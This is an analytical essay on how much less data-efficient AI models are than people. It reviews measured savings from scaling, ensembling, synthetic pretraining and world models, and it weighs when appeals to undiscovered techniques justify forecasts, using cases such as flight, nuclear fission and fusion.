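An economy-changing system and a data-efficient one could arrive years apart, so forecasts should date them separately. Knoche argues that models could automate jobs rapidly even if they remained 100 times less data-efficient than people. One of his readers expects larger LLMs to reach a limited kind of AGI that would learn deep skills slowly and so wouldn't quickly lead to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The gap could be short if these slow learners helped to find a more data-efficient method. A data-efficient system could also come first, in a laboratory, and take years to become a product.

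Evidence about one date can therefore mislead people about the other. Rising revenue shows that training for common tasks pays, which can be true even if models learn very inefficiently. Bouchard makes the opposite inference, that AI companies' valuations must collapse because their models can't do what investors expect. But if the amortised-cost reply is right, the companies could prosper even if Bouchard is right about how slowly their models learn.

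How driverless taxis spread would be more informative than how many there are. A person can hire a car in an unfamiliar city and drive away within minutes. If Waymo keeps growing by mapping and testing one area at a time, its growth will be weak evidence of data efficiency. A fleet that could start work in a snowy foreign city without new maps, local training data or remote help would be much stronger evidence that the gap with human drivers had closed.

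## Whether known methods could close the gap

Engineers know several ways to reach the same performance with less data. They can enlarge the network, train it repeatedly on the same text, generate more text from what they have, or let an agent practise inside a learned model of its surroundings. Researchers have measured how much data most of these methods save, so it is possible to estimate how much of the gap with human data efficiency they could close together.

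### Larger networks

Larger networks generally need less data, so Knoche thinks the brain's size explains part of human data efficiency. The brain has 150 trillion synapses, roughly 15 times the rumoured 10 trillion parameters of Claude Mythos, one of the largest models. Patel replies in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that even an infinitely large network would still need about a tenth of the data.

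His reply uses a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. It is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they trained:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss on new text, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers choose *A*, *B*, *E*, α and β to fit the results of many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues got about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart and got 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β.

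Training takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. On a fixed budget, raising *N* by 1 per cent means cutting *D* by about 1 per cent. The first change removes about α per cent of the size term, and the second adds about β per cent of the data term. At the best split these cancel out:

α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β. An infinitely large network has no size term. To reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, *D*′, it needs:

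*B*/*D*′^β = (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β

Rearranging gives the saving in data:

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

An infinitely large network would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 8.5 with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, or about 7 with those of Besiroglu and colleagues. A network 15 times as large would reduce it by a factor of only about 4. Counting each synapse as many parameters wouldn't raise the limit, which already allows for infinitely many.

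The fit by Besiroglu and colleagues can also be used to estimate what a network could learn from a human amount of language. After training on 200 million tokens, an infinitely large network would have about as much uncertainty about the next token as a choice among 42 equally likely tokens. For a network of the best size trained on 10 trillion tokens, the uncertainty would be equivalent to a choice among about 7.

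The derivation assumes that the original network had the best size for its computing budget, which means about 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers often train smaller networks on more text because small networks are cheaper to run, and some use 2,000 tokens per parameter. By the same algebra, such a network would need about 160 times less data if it were infinitely large. Small models therefore need so much data partly because their developers chose to keep them small. This matters less for the largest models. Patel's figures of 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens give exactly 20 tokens per parameter.

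The formula also treats size and data as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this produces errors of several per cent when one is large and the other small. They got better predictions from a version that ties the two together:

*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^*k*

The extra exponent *k* changes the fitted values of α and β but not the derivation, because whatever minimizes the sum in brackets also minimizes the loss. Videau and colleagues report exponents for the old and new formulas on two large sets of training runs, and these give savings by a factor of between 2.7 and 14. Patel's factor of ten is therefore about the right size, though nobody knows the exact factor.

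Applying any of these formulas to the brain is much riskier. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the old formula fitted worst for five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. A person who has taken in 200 million words has just over one word per million synapses. No experiment comes near that ratio, and people don't learn by the training method used in the runs the formulas were fitted to.

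If brains follow a similar law, their size explains a factor of about ten at most, far less than the ratios in the tens of thousands that come from counting words. If they follow a different law, size might explain much more, but only because brains learn differently. Byrnes accepts that the size explanation is coherent, but rejects it because the brain differs from an LLM in so many other ways. For example, it keeps learning throughout life, and its circuits look nothing like an LLM's layers.

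### More from the same text

A better training method can change the scaling law. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how much a network could learn from a fixed collection of text with unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens, which is Patel's estimate of how much language a person encounters by adulthood. Repeating the text helped at first, but after too many passes the networks fitted the quirks of that text and did worse on new text. Making the networks larger eventually had the same effect.

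The researchers prevented this with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Their largest networks needed about 30 times the usual amount. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. This may work because networks with different random starting points learn to rely on different features of the text.

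To express the improvement as a saving in data, researchers calculate how much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gives a curve for the standard method, with *D* in billions of tokens:

loss = 1.30/*D*^0.23 + 1.89

With 200 million tokens, the standard method reaches a loss of 3.77. Kim and colleagues estimated that an ensemble with an unlimited number of networks, each of unlimited size, could reach 3.17 on the same text. On this curve, the standard method would need about 1.07 billion tokens to match that, or a little over five times as many. Kim and colleagues put the ratio at 5.17. The best ensemble they trained had five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, and it reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75.

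An ensemble takes more compute to run than one network, but most of the extra compute is avoidable. The researchers had an ensemble of eight networks write new text, then trained a single small network on that text and the original. The small network kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage.

Kim and colleagues also tried their methods on a model that had already finished pretraining, which is a closer test of how much data a model needs to learn one more skill. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while one model trained conventionally on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 per cent. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But smaller batches and repeated text had already raised a single model's score from 30.6 to 35.8 per cent, so a good part of the gain came from improving a poorly tuned baseline.

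*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving for training from scratch. The researchers used Slowrun, a benchmark that limits training data to 100 million tokens of web text. It was made by Q Labs, the company where most of them work. Their program repeatedly raises and lowers the size of the training steps and saves a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. Later copies also learn from the predictions of the copy before them. The program then averages the copies' predictions, giving more weight to the copies that contribute most to predicting text held back from training. The researchers present this averaging as a rough, practical relative of Solomonoff induction.

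An ordinary ensemble trained for 256 passes in total already cut the data needed on this benchmark by a factor of about 10. The new method cut it by a factor of about 12 with the same number of passes, and 12.9 with 960 passes, so nearly four times as much training added less than a tenth to the saving. The finished system also had little knowledge. It scored 49 per cent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that usually have four answer choices (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles). Random web pages are a poor source for learning science, so this score doesn't prove that the system learns slowly. But even with a 12.9-fold saving, a model at this scale still falls far short of an educated teenager.

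More computing power can't always make these methods practical. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best results can require a prohibitive number of training steps. The steps have to happen one after another, so a company can't simply buy more chips to finish sooner. According to *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), the benefits of repeating a collection and of paraphrasing it both level off. Paraphrasing works better for small networks with little data, while repetition works better as network and collection size grow.

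### Text written from other text

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes beyond paraphrasing. It finds pairs of related documents in a collection, trains a model to write one when given the other, then runs that model over the whole collection and adds the new documents to the training data. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it makes little use of the connections between articles that explain the same idea. A model trained to write one such article from another must learn what they have in common.

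*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) compares the method with a model that read the original collection 20 times and with one that had unlimited fresh text, all trained with the same amount of computation. Knoche reports that the method achieved up to about 60 per cent of the gain in question-answering that came from 20 times as much unique text. If accuracy rises by the same amount each time the data doubles, the method was equivalent to having about six times as much text, since 20^0.6 ≈ 6. This estimate is rough and is based on the best result reported.

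Some researchers have tried training networks on data without words before training them on text. Lee and colleagues (2026) used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change together, each according to the same rule about its neighbours. They generated many such rules at random and trained a network to predict how the grids would develop, which required inferring each rule from examples. They then trained the network on text. They reported up to about 6 per cent lower perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the network's predictions. They also reported that their network did better than one first trained on ten times as many tokens of web text. Knoche gave this as his main example of a method that saves both data and computation.

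That example has looked much weaker since October, when Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) published *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They reproduced the result with the original settings and got 5.4 per cent lower perplexity. Then they made the random starting values in one part of the network much smaller. This improved every version, but it helped the network without automata more, and the gap closed. When added to the usual text training, the automata still helped networks that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens.

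Stern and colleagues also compared methods that used the same total computation. Using some of it to train on automata never beat using all of it to train on text, even when there were only 100 million tokens of text and the network had to train on them repeatedly. A network with very little text may still learn something useful about language from automata, but in the most careful test so far, automata did not save both data and computation.

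### Practice inside a learned model

An agent that acts can generate experience as well as reuse it. In model-based RL, this usually involves four steps:

- The agent acts for a while and records what it observed, what it did and what reward followed.
- It trains a network, called a world model, to predict the next situation and reward from the current situation and an action.
- It starts from recorded situations, tries different actions inside the world model, and finds out which lead to high predicted rewards.
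- It makes those actions more likely, then returns to the real environment to collect more experience.

Suppose an agent has recorded 100,000 real steps and uses its world model to simulate ten 15-step futures from each. This gives it 15 million simulated steps to practise on. The futures can't be much longer, because errors build up. If the world model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, a 15-step future is entirely right 86 per cent of the time, but a 100-step future only 37 per cent.

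EfficientZero V2 (2024) also plans in this way, and it goes back over old experience with its improved model. Wang and colleagues tested it on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 actions in each, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its average score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29.

Scores on individual games differ widely from the average. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. In Crazy Climber, it scored about 112,000 against the human player's 36,000. In Private Eye, a detective game where points are rare, it scored 100 against the human player's score of about 70,000. In nine games, the human player outscored every deep RL program in the comparison. Those games tend to require long plans, patient timing or a thorough search of a maze.

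A world model can't predict a reward the agent has never encountered, so imagined practice helps little until the agent finds one. People search more sensibly because they already know what doors and keys are for, as Dubey and colleagues showed with their game. EfficientZero V2 is therefore evidence that a program can learn reflexes and short-range tactics from scratch in about the time a person would need, but not that it can explore as well as a person.

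Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), learned from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players dig for materials and turn them into tools. It learned to predict the video, then practised entirely inside its own predictions, without playing the real game. When the researchers tested it in the real game, it managed to find diamonds, which takes a long series of steps. It clearly outperformed earlier programs that had imitated 100 times as much recorded play.

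In another test, the researchers gave the system all 2,500 hours of video but the matching key presses and mouse movements for only 100 hours. The system still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions. This bears on Bouchard's point that AI can't learn from video as LLMs learn from text. Video without recorded actions is plentiful, and Dreamer 4 could use it after seeing a small amount with actions attached. But its designers also had labels for important events, which they used as rewards, and the video amounted to more than a year of full-time play in one game.

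LLM developers make little use of such methods. Some train their models with simulated users, but nobody has shown a world model general enough for the range of tasks LLMs perform. One of Knoche's readers pointed out that developers often don't need one. In programming, running the code takes less compute and is more accurate than predicting what it would do. World models should therefore help most where real attempts are slow or expensive, as in robotics.

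The same reader thinks an important part is still missing, because most world models predict one small action at a time, whereas someone planning a trip thinks about getting to the airport, not about each leg movement. Self-driving cars also suggest that a world model isn't enough, since Waymo and Tesla both train their software inside learned simulators and have still used a great deal of driving data. The cars' small computers may partly explain this.

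### What the savings come to

The table lists these savings. The original result for cellular automata was a gain in perplexity, converted here into a data saving at 1 billion tokens using the standard method's curve.

| Method | Saving in data | Basis | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely large network | 7 to 8.5 times | Derived from scaling laws | Unlimited |
| Weight decay, repetition and ensembles (Kim and colleagues) | 3.75 times | Measured on 200 million tokens | Five large networks, several passes each |
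| Repetition and weighted copies (Mandal and colleagues) | 12.9 times | Measured on 100 million tokens | 960 passes |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | About 6 times | Rough conversion of the best result | Finding pairs and writing new text |
| Cellular automata first | 1.2 times, or none with better starting values | Measured, then converted | Small |
| Dreamer 4 | Over 100 times | Minecraft, compared with imitation | Learning and running a world model |

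If all the methods for text were independent, their savings would multiply. Taking the higher figure for network size and leaving out Kim and colleagues, whose method overlaps almost completely with that of Mandal and colleagues, the product is:

8.5 × 12.9 × 6 × 1.2 ≈ 790

This estimate is too generous. The network that Mandal and colleagues used already had 18 parameters for every token, so it had most of the benefit of size. The gain from automata disappeared under better conditions. Without those two factors, the product is 12.9 × 6, or about 77. Even that is optimistic, because both remaining methods find patterns that a single ordinary reading misses, and a pattern that both methods find can only be counted once.

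A model trained on 10 trillion tokens takes in about 50,000 times as many words as an average person. A 77-fold reduction in the data needed would still leave a gap of about 650-fold, or 6,500-fold for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. On Patel's count of sensory experience, the gap is only 100-fold to 10,000-fold, and the same reduction would leave between 1.3-fold and 130-fold. Whether known methods come close therefore depends heavily on how one counts what a child sees and hears. Evidence from blind and deafblind people suggests that the quantity of sensory data contributes little to human intelligence. If so, the larger remaining gaps are the relevant ones.

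There is no good reason to multiply by Dreamer 4's factor of 100 as well, though doing so would give 7,700 and cover most of the gap in words at 10 trillion tokens. Dreamer 4 reduced the need for recordings of people playing a game, and pretraining on text involves neither actions nor rewards. The factor also depended on how badly the imitation methods that Dreamer 4 was compared with used their data.

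The saving from the text methods may also not hold at larger scales. Kim and colleagues tested theirs on up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict that the saving will stay about the same for larger collections, but a leading model trains on thousands of times more. The gain from automata vanished over a much smaller increase in data, though it was also much smaller to begin with.

Nearly every method that saves data does so by using more computation on each example, as Knoche says. This counts against the hope that ordinary progress will produce a learner that needs little data and little computation. The results give less support to his claim that known methods would close most of the gap, because the measured savings are too small to show it. For that claim he relies more on the better priors that a model gets from broad training, and the results provide little evidence of how much data such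 priors save when a model learns a new skill.

### Programmes that bet on something else

Several researchers and companies expect that closing the remaining gap will require a different kind of learner. Byrnes thinks the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout and starts with random connections. People with basically the same brain design as their ancestors invented farming, science and rockets, although evolution had not prepared them for any of these. Byrnes infers that the algorithm is general and fairly simple.

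Byrnes uses running a restaurant as an example of the difference the algorithm would make. He expects an LLM company to collect files from many successful restaurants or build a simulated one for training, which no human owner has ever had to do. He has published essays on how the brain might work and on the dangers of brain-like machines, but he says nobody has discovered the algorithm, so there is no result to compare with those in the table.

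One of his critics points out that several rival network designs match the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, without clearly beating it. The critic thinks this suggests that scale matters more than the choice of algorithm. Another reader answered that the limit could come from the approach the designs share. The evidence fits both views, because researchers trained all of these networks in much the same way. A third reader suspects that what LLMs lack corresponds to older parts of the brain beneath the cortex, in which case AGI could be an LLM with extra parts.

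Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued for world models in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He proposed a machine that learns from observation how the world behaves, then plans by predicting the results of its actions. It would predict abstract features of a scene instead of every pixel, since many details are unpredictable and don't matter. The paper describes a design but doesn't report a working system. The results from Dreamer 4 and EfficientZero V2 give some support for learning a world model and planning with it, but they don't test LeCun's design.

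LeCun argues, in part, that text provides little information. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in 57 times as much data as a text collection of 10 trillion tokens. Knoche corrected the assumed data rate of each optic nerve fibre from 80 bits a second to about 10, which alone reduces the ratio to about 7.

Investors have started to fund companies with similar hopes. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* says that Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million from GV, Sequoia and Index. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1 million times as data-efficient as current models. It plans to look for new measures of error and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, which trains nearly all neural networks by adjusting them in small steps to reduce error. Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation and was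 seeking $500 million to $1 billion for it. He wants models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience.

These are aims, and The Decoder gives no measured results for either company. The aims also differ greatly in size. A hundredfold saving is only a little more than the optimistic product of 77 for known methods, while closing the gap that Flapping Airplanes describes would take at least 1,000 times more than that. Knoche doubts that a replacement for gradient descent will provide a saving that large. Researchers have proposed many variants of gradient descent over the past decade, and Adam, a standard version, is still widely used. This is a reason to expect little from further variants, but it is weaker evidence about methods that don't use gradient descent at all.

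Continual learning has made less measurable progress. Fellous and colleagues wrote after an August 2025 workshop that attempts to add it to LLMs damage what the models learned in their initial training. Despite its title, *Continually self-improving AI* does not show a model learning a job over months of work. One of its methods, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, takes place before a model is released.

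In small-scale experiments with automata, Stern and colleagues found that networks gradually lost their skill at predicting the grids once they began training on text. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training prevented the loss. To protect everything a model knows this way, a developer would have to keep the old data and keep training on it. Fellous and colleagues point out that people consolidate new memories during sleep with little harm to older ones.

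## When an appeal to an unknown future technique is a good argument

Even with the data savings measured so far, machines would still need far more text than people do. Anyone who expects a machine to close this gap must believe either that broad training will supply the missing priors, as Knoche does, or that someone will find a method nobody knows today. An argument that uses the second belief as a premise is an appeal to a future technique. People use such appeals to argue for four conclusions, which need different kinds of support.

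| Conclusion | Example | Support it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible | Some machine could learn to drive from 30 hours of lessons | An existing case or a plausible mechanism, and no theory that forbids it |
| It will happen eventually | Researchers will one day work out how the brain learns | Reasons to think that people can find the method, can afford it and will keep looking |
| It will happen by a certain date | Someone will build such a machine by 2050 | Evidence about speed, such as how long similar discoveries took or how many parts are still missing |
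| The system will have a certain property | It will run on one gaming card | A reason why any method that worked, or the likeliest one, would have that property |

It is easy to overlook that claims about a future technique's properties need separate support. Some properties follow from the task. For example, any aeroplane in level flight has to produce lift equal to its weight. Other properties come from the example that inspired the idea, and these are less safe to assume. Airliners don't flap their wings as birds do. Data efficiency could be a property of this second kind, since people have it but a machine might do the same work after far more training.

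### Whether anyone can predict a discovery

The best-known argument against predicting discoveries comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked the belief that scientific laws of history allow people to foresee its course. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the outline from his preface:

- The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
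- Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
- Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper supports the premise about scientific knowledge by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could describe tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. Popper admitted that this argument was not a logical proof. He later offered one, in a book published in 1982, meant to show that no predictor, human or mechanical, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

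In *Against Bayesianism*, the physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, told the podcaster Joe Walker that a forecast of energy production made in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could produce useful energy. Deutsch adds that even a forecaster who somehow knew that nuclear power was coming might have concluded that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, without foreseeing that an environmental movement would turn people against it. So even when we know that a technique will arrive, we still know little about how it will affect the world.

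Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it yet. Similarly, students can't know the answer to an exam question whose answer they don't know, but that doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably shape the future as they shaped the past, but says that this is a conjecture from experience and that Popper has not proved it.

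The same article mentions people who predicted television at the beginning of the twentieth century without knowing how to build one. The article doesn't rely on this example, but it matters more here than the point about definitions. Describing how a discovery works may amount to making it, but people can describe what it will do before anyone has made it. In the same way, a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without foreseeing the moves.

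However, the weak player's confidence comes from the grandmaster's record, and nobody has a record of inventing AGI. The strength of a prediction that researchers will solve a problem therefore depends on the evidence that they have solved similar ones.

Deutsch also rejects assigning probabilities to any future that depends on new ideas. In the online discussion *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, one reader replied that a forecaster can give some probability to a "technological solution" without saying what it is. Leaving unknown discoveries out of a forecast amounts to predicting that none will matter, a mistake Deutsch's forecaster of 1900 would have made.

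Popper accepted some kinds of forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, so they know the necessary conditions will hold. Human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. On this view, "AGI by 2050" is a prophecy, while "if someone finds the brain's learning method, a computer will be able to run it" is a conditional prediction, and people can examine the evidence for it today.

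### When the causes of a trend run out

Popper also argued that believers in laws of history mistake trends for laws. A law holds everywhere, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. For example, someone who had only seen years that began with 19 might have expected the next century's years to begin with 19 too.

Deutsch's remedy is to ask for explanations that are hard to vary. Physics Today's review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* describes good explanations as fragile, because they are difficult to alter without losing their power to explain. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains why Australia has summer in December, and nobody could change that explanation so that Australia and Europe had summer at the same time. A story about a god's moods would fit either pattern. *David Deutsch*, a summary of his 2009 talk, describes this as much the same as Occam's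 razor, since an explanation with fewer adjustable parts is harder to adjust to fit the facts.

Bouchard applies both ideas to AI in an online exchange about reinforcement learning. LLMs have improved mainly because developers gave them more data and computation. If developers can't keep increasing these much longer, a forecaster who still extends the trend has to assume that some new cause will take over. But "somebody will think of something" fits a breakthrough in 2 years, 20 years or 200, so it doesn't explain why the trend should continue at its present speed.

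Bouchard then asks what people would have expected if LLMs had made no progress in the previous seven years. Somebody could still have invented a vastly more efficient form of RL at any time, but few people would have predicted it soon. Bouchard thinks LLM progress has almost nothing to do with the efficiency of RL, so it gives no reason to predict such an invention now.

Another participant suggested several reasons for expecting a breakthrough: companies keep advances in RL secret, LLMs can now judge answers during training, and researchers have far more computation for experiments. Bouchard answered that secrecy could have hidden a breakthrough in any of the past ten years. Developers had also been training with LLM judges and automatically checked tasks for about three years, so past results should already reflect most of the benefit. More chips would help if the bottleneck were testing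 ideas, but it might be coming up with them. Bouchard gives a similar answer to people who point to the growing number of researchers and amount of funding. More of both helps, but nobody knows how much of either it takes to produce a particular idea, and little of the money seems to go to fundamental research.

This is a sound objection to extrapolating a trend without explaining what will sustain it. But a trend can have a deeper cause that keeps producing new immediate causes as the old ones run out. Chipmakers made transistors smaller for decades by switching techniques whenever an old one reached its limit, because the rewards kept many people searching for new ones. By the middle of that period, a forecaster had good reason to expect another new technique without knowing what it would be.

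The record in AI is shorter. When making LLMs larger stopped improving their scores on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, developers got further gains from reasoning and test-time training. This is some evidence that the field can find new ways to make progress when old ones stop working, but one such change is far weaker evidence than decades of them.

Bouchard's objection also has little force against Byrnes, who expects LLMs never to become AGI, so he bases his case on the brain and has no LLM trend to extend. In a separate debate in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, Byrnes challenged Bouchard's prediction that a new paradigm is extremely unlikely to get from first idea to AGI within seven years. He distinguished a strong claim, that the chance of this is below 10 per cent, from a weak one, that it is below 90 per cent. Saying that the work could easily take longer supports only the weak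 claim. Bouchard replied that the strong view was "just an intuition from observing progress in AI", and that Byrnes was expressing an intuition too.

Bouchard argued in that debate that knowing future science is equivalent to creating it, and was not sure that anyone could even say which new science was likely. This uncertainty is a reason to doubt confident forecasts in either direction, including Bouchard's own. Concluding that no method is near because none is known is an argument from ignorance, unless we would probably have seen signs of a near method by now.

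### Promises and first steps

Sometimes people appeal to future science to protect a theory from present evidence. Popper complained about this in *The New Promissory Materialism*. Faced with objections to the view that mental states are brain states, some materialists had fallen back on promising that people would stop talking about thoughts and feelings as brain research advanced, just as they had stopped talking seriously about witches.

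Popper called this a baseless prophecy, because its supporters neither surveyed recent brain research nor tried to answer the objections. He imagined a materialist replying that later theories have often corrected well-tested ones. Popper agreed that all knowledge is fallible, but pointed out that someone could use the same reply to question whether cats or elephants exist. He called the materialist's reply "a cheque drawn against his future prospects". He did not say that the promised theory was impossible.

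Promises of this kind are common in arguments about AI. Suppose someone claims that LLMs are on course to become AGI, and a critic shows that they learn a certain skill only from thousands of examples. Saying that a future technique will fix this doesn't answer the critic, because the claim was about LLMs and the future technique might replace them. The reply would be fair if the critic had said that no machine could ever learn the skill quickly. Popper's complaint also applies less to someone who has surveyed the research and can say which difficulties remain.

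In the 1960s, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel identified a related mistake that he called the first-step fallacy: treating an early success as evidence that the remaining steps will succeed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, said that climbing a hill doesn't assure anyone of reaching the sky. He also doubted that there was any reason to think AI had made progress towards its goal.

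Early success in AI has often led people to expect later advances too soon. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. He was right that a computer would win, but it took 40 years for one to beat the champion in a match. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote in 2010 that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. Chalmers noted that many of the failed predictions had not been obviously unreasonable at the time, which he took as a reason for caution about new ones.

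Critics can make the opposite mistake by treating an early failure as permanent. In 1967 Dreyfus explained why robots were so difficult to build. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked Dreyfus's claim that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. In 2024 DeepMind reported that its robot arm had won 13 of 29 table-tennis matches against people.

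A first step is good evidence when it removes an obstacle that people had identified in advance, especially the one they thought hardest. It is much weaker evidence if it leaves the main obstacle in place. Judging a first step this way requires some idea of what the obstacles are, which researchers often lack before they have a method.

### Flight, chain reactions, fusion and perpetual motion

Birds were only a partial existence proof for aeroplanes, because the heaviest flying birds weigh about 20 kilograms, much less than a machine with a pilot and an engine. In the 1890s people flew in gliders, which showed that wings could carry a person. The main problems left were controlling the craft and building a light enough engine.

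Even at that stage, the people closest to success could not predict when it would come. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, notes in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away.

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made a more instructive error in September 1933, when he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Physicists could already split nuclei by firing particles at them, and a hit could release far more energy than the particle had carried. But nearly all the particles missed, so the process as a whole used more energy than it released. Rutherford was right about this method, but he wrongly extended his judgement to methods he did not know.

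The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London and soon thought of another method. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could release four, then eight. Starting from a single neutron, the number after 80 rounds would be:

2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

That is about as many neutrons as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard did not know which element would behave like this, or whether any would. He tried several without success and had almost given up by late 1938, when chemists in Berlin found the first evidence that neutrons split uranium. According to Yudkowsky, Enrico Fermi was still 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he oversaw the first one in 1942.

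Szilard had a mechanism with one missing part, and physicists could look for that part by testing the elements. His appeal to an unknown discovery was therefore much better than a general hope that science would find a way, even though nobody in 1933 knew of a natural nuclear chain reaction that could serve as an existence proof.

Yudkowsky concludes that important technologies often seem decades away five years before they appear, even to the scientists most closely involved. The examples of Wright and Fermi are good evidence that this can happen but weak evidence of how often it does, because a list of pessimists who were soon proved wrong leaves out people who said "fifty years" and were right or too optimistic.

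Fusion power is the obvious example of something known to be possible that has still been hard to build. The sun runs on fusion, and bombs have released fusion energy on Earth since the 1950s. Yet the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2018 that controlled fusion had been forty years away for well over sixty years (quoted by AI Impacts). Bouchard also uses fusion to show that an accepted theoretical possibility and an enormous incentive don't guarantee a working machine.

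The sun is a poorer existence proof for a power station than it seems. Its own gravity holds its fuel together, and its core produces only about 280 watts per cubic metre. At that rate, a one-gigawatt power station would need 3.6 million cubic metres of fuel:

1,000,000,000 / 280 ≈ 3,600,000

Engineers therefore have to heat the fuel to far higher temperatures than the sun does, and use magnets or lasers in place of gravity. In December 2022 a laboratory in California got more energy from a fusion fuel pellet than its lasers delivered to the target. That was a first step, but the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as they delivered.

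Another of Brooks's examples bears on Knoche's view that researchers already know the missing parts in outline. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and in 1967 Rainer Weiss sketched the method that eventually detected them. The detection came in 2015, 48 years after physicists had the right idea. Brooks suspects that human-level AI is harder still and will take hundreds of years. But he chose slow cases to make his point, just as Yudkowsky chose cases where success came soon after doubt, so neither list gives a base rate.

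Perpetual motion differs from all of these because a machine that gave out more energy than it took in would violate a well-tested theory, the conservation of energy. An inventor can say that scientists have abandoned accepted theories before, but this is the reply that Popper rejected. It applies to every theory, so it gives no particular reason to doubt this one. The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual motion machines in 1775, decades before physicists established conservation of energy as a general law. A long record of failure can therefore justify giving up before anyone can fully explain it.

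Alchemists, like the inventors, were attempting something impossible. They tried to make gold from lead by chemistry, but chemical reactions only rearrange atoms and can't turn one element into another. No theory known at the time ruled out their plan. An existence proof is valuable partly because it excludes hidden obstacles of this kind, at least for methods close enough to the example.

### What makes an appeal reasonable

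These cases suggest five signs that an appeal to a future technique is reasonable: an existence proof, no theoretical barrier, partial successes, sustained effort, and a possible finding that would count against it. The table compares the cases on the first four.

| Goal | Existence proof | Theoretical bar | Partial successes | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, seen from 1901 | Birds | None | Gliders that carried people | Decades | Success in 1903 |
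| Nuclear chain reaction, from 1933 | None known | None | Physicists had split nuclei | Small until 1939 | Success in 1942 |
| Fusion power, from the 1950s | The sun | None | Fusion bombs | Decades of large programmes | No power station by 2018 |
| Perpetual motion | None | Conservation of energy | None | Centuries | Failure |
| Data-efficient AGI, from 2026 | The brain | None established | Quick learning of small games, and savings in training data | Huge for AI in general, smaller for this problem | Unknown |

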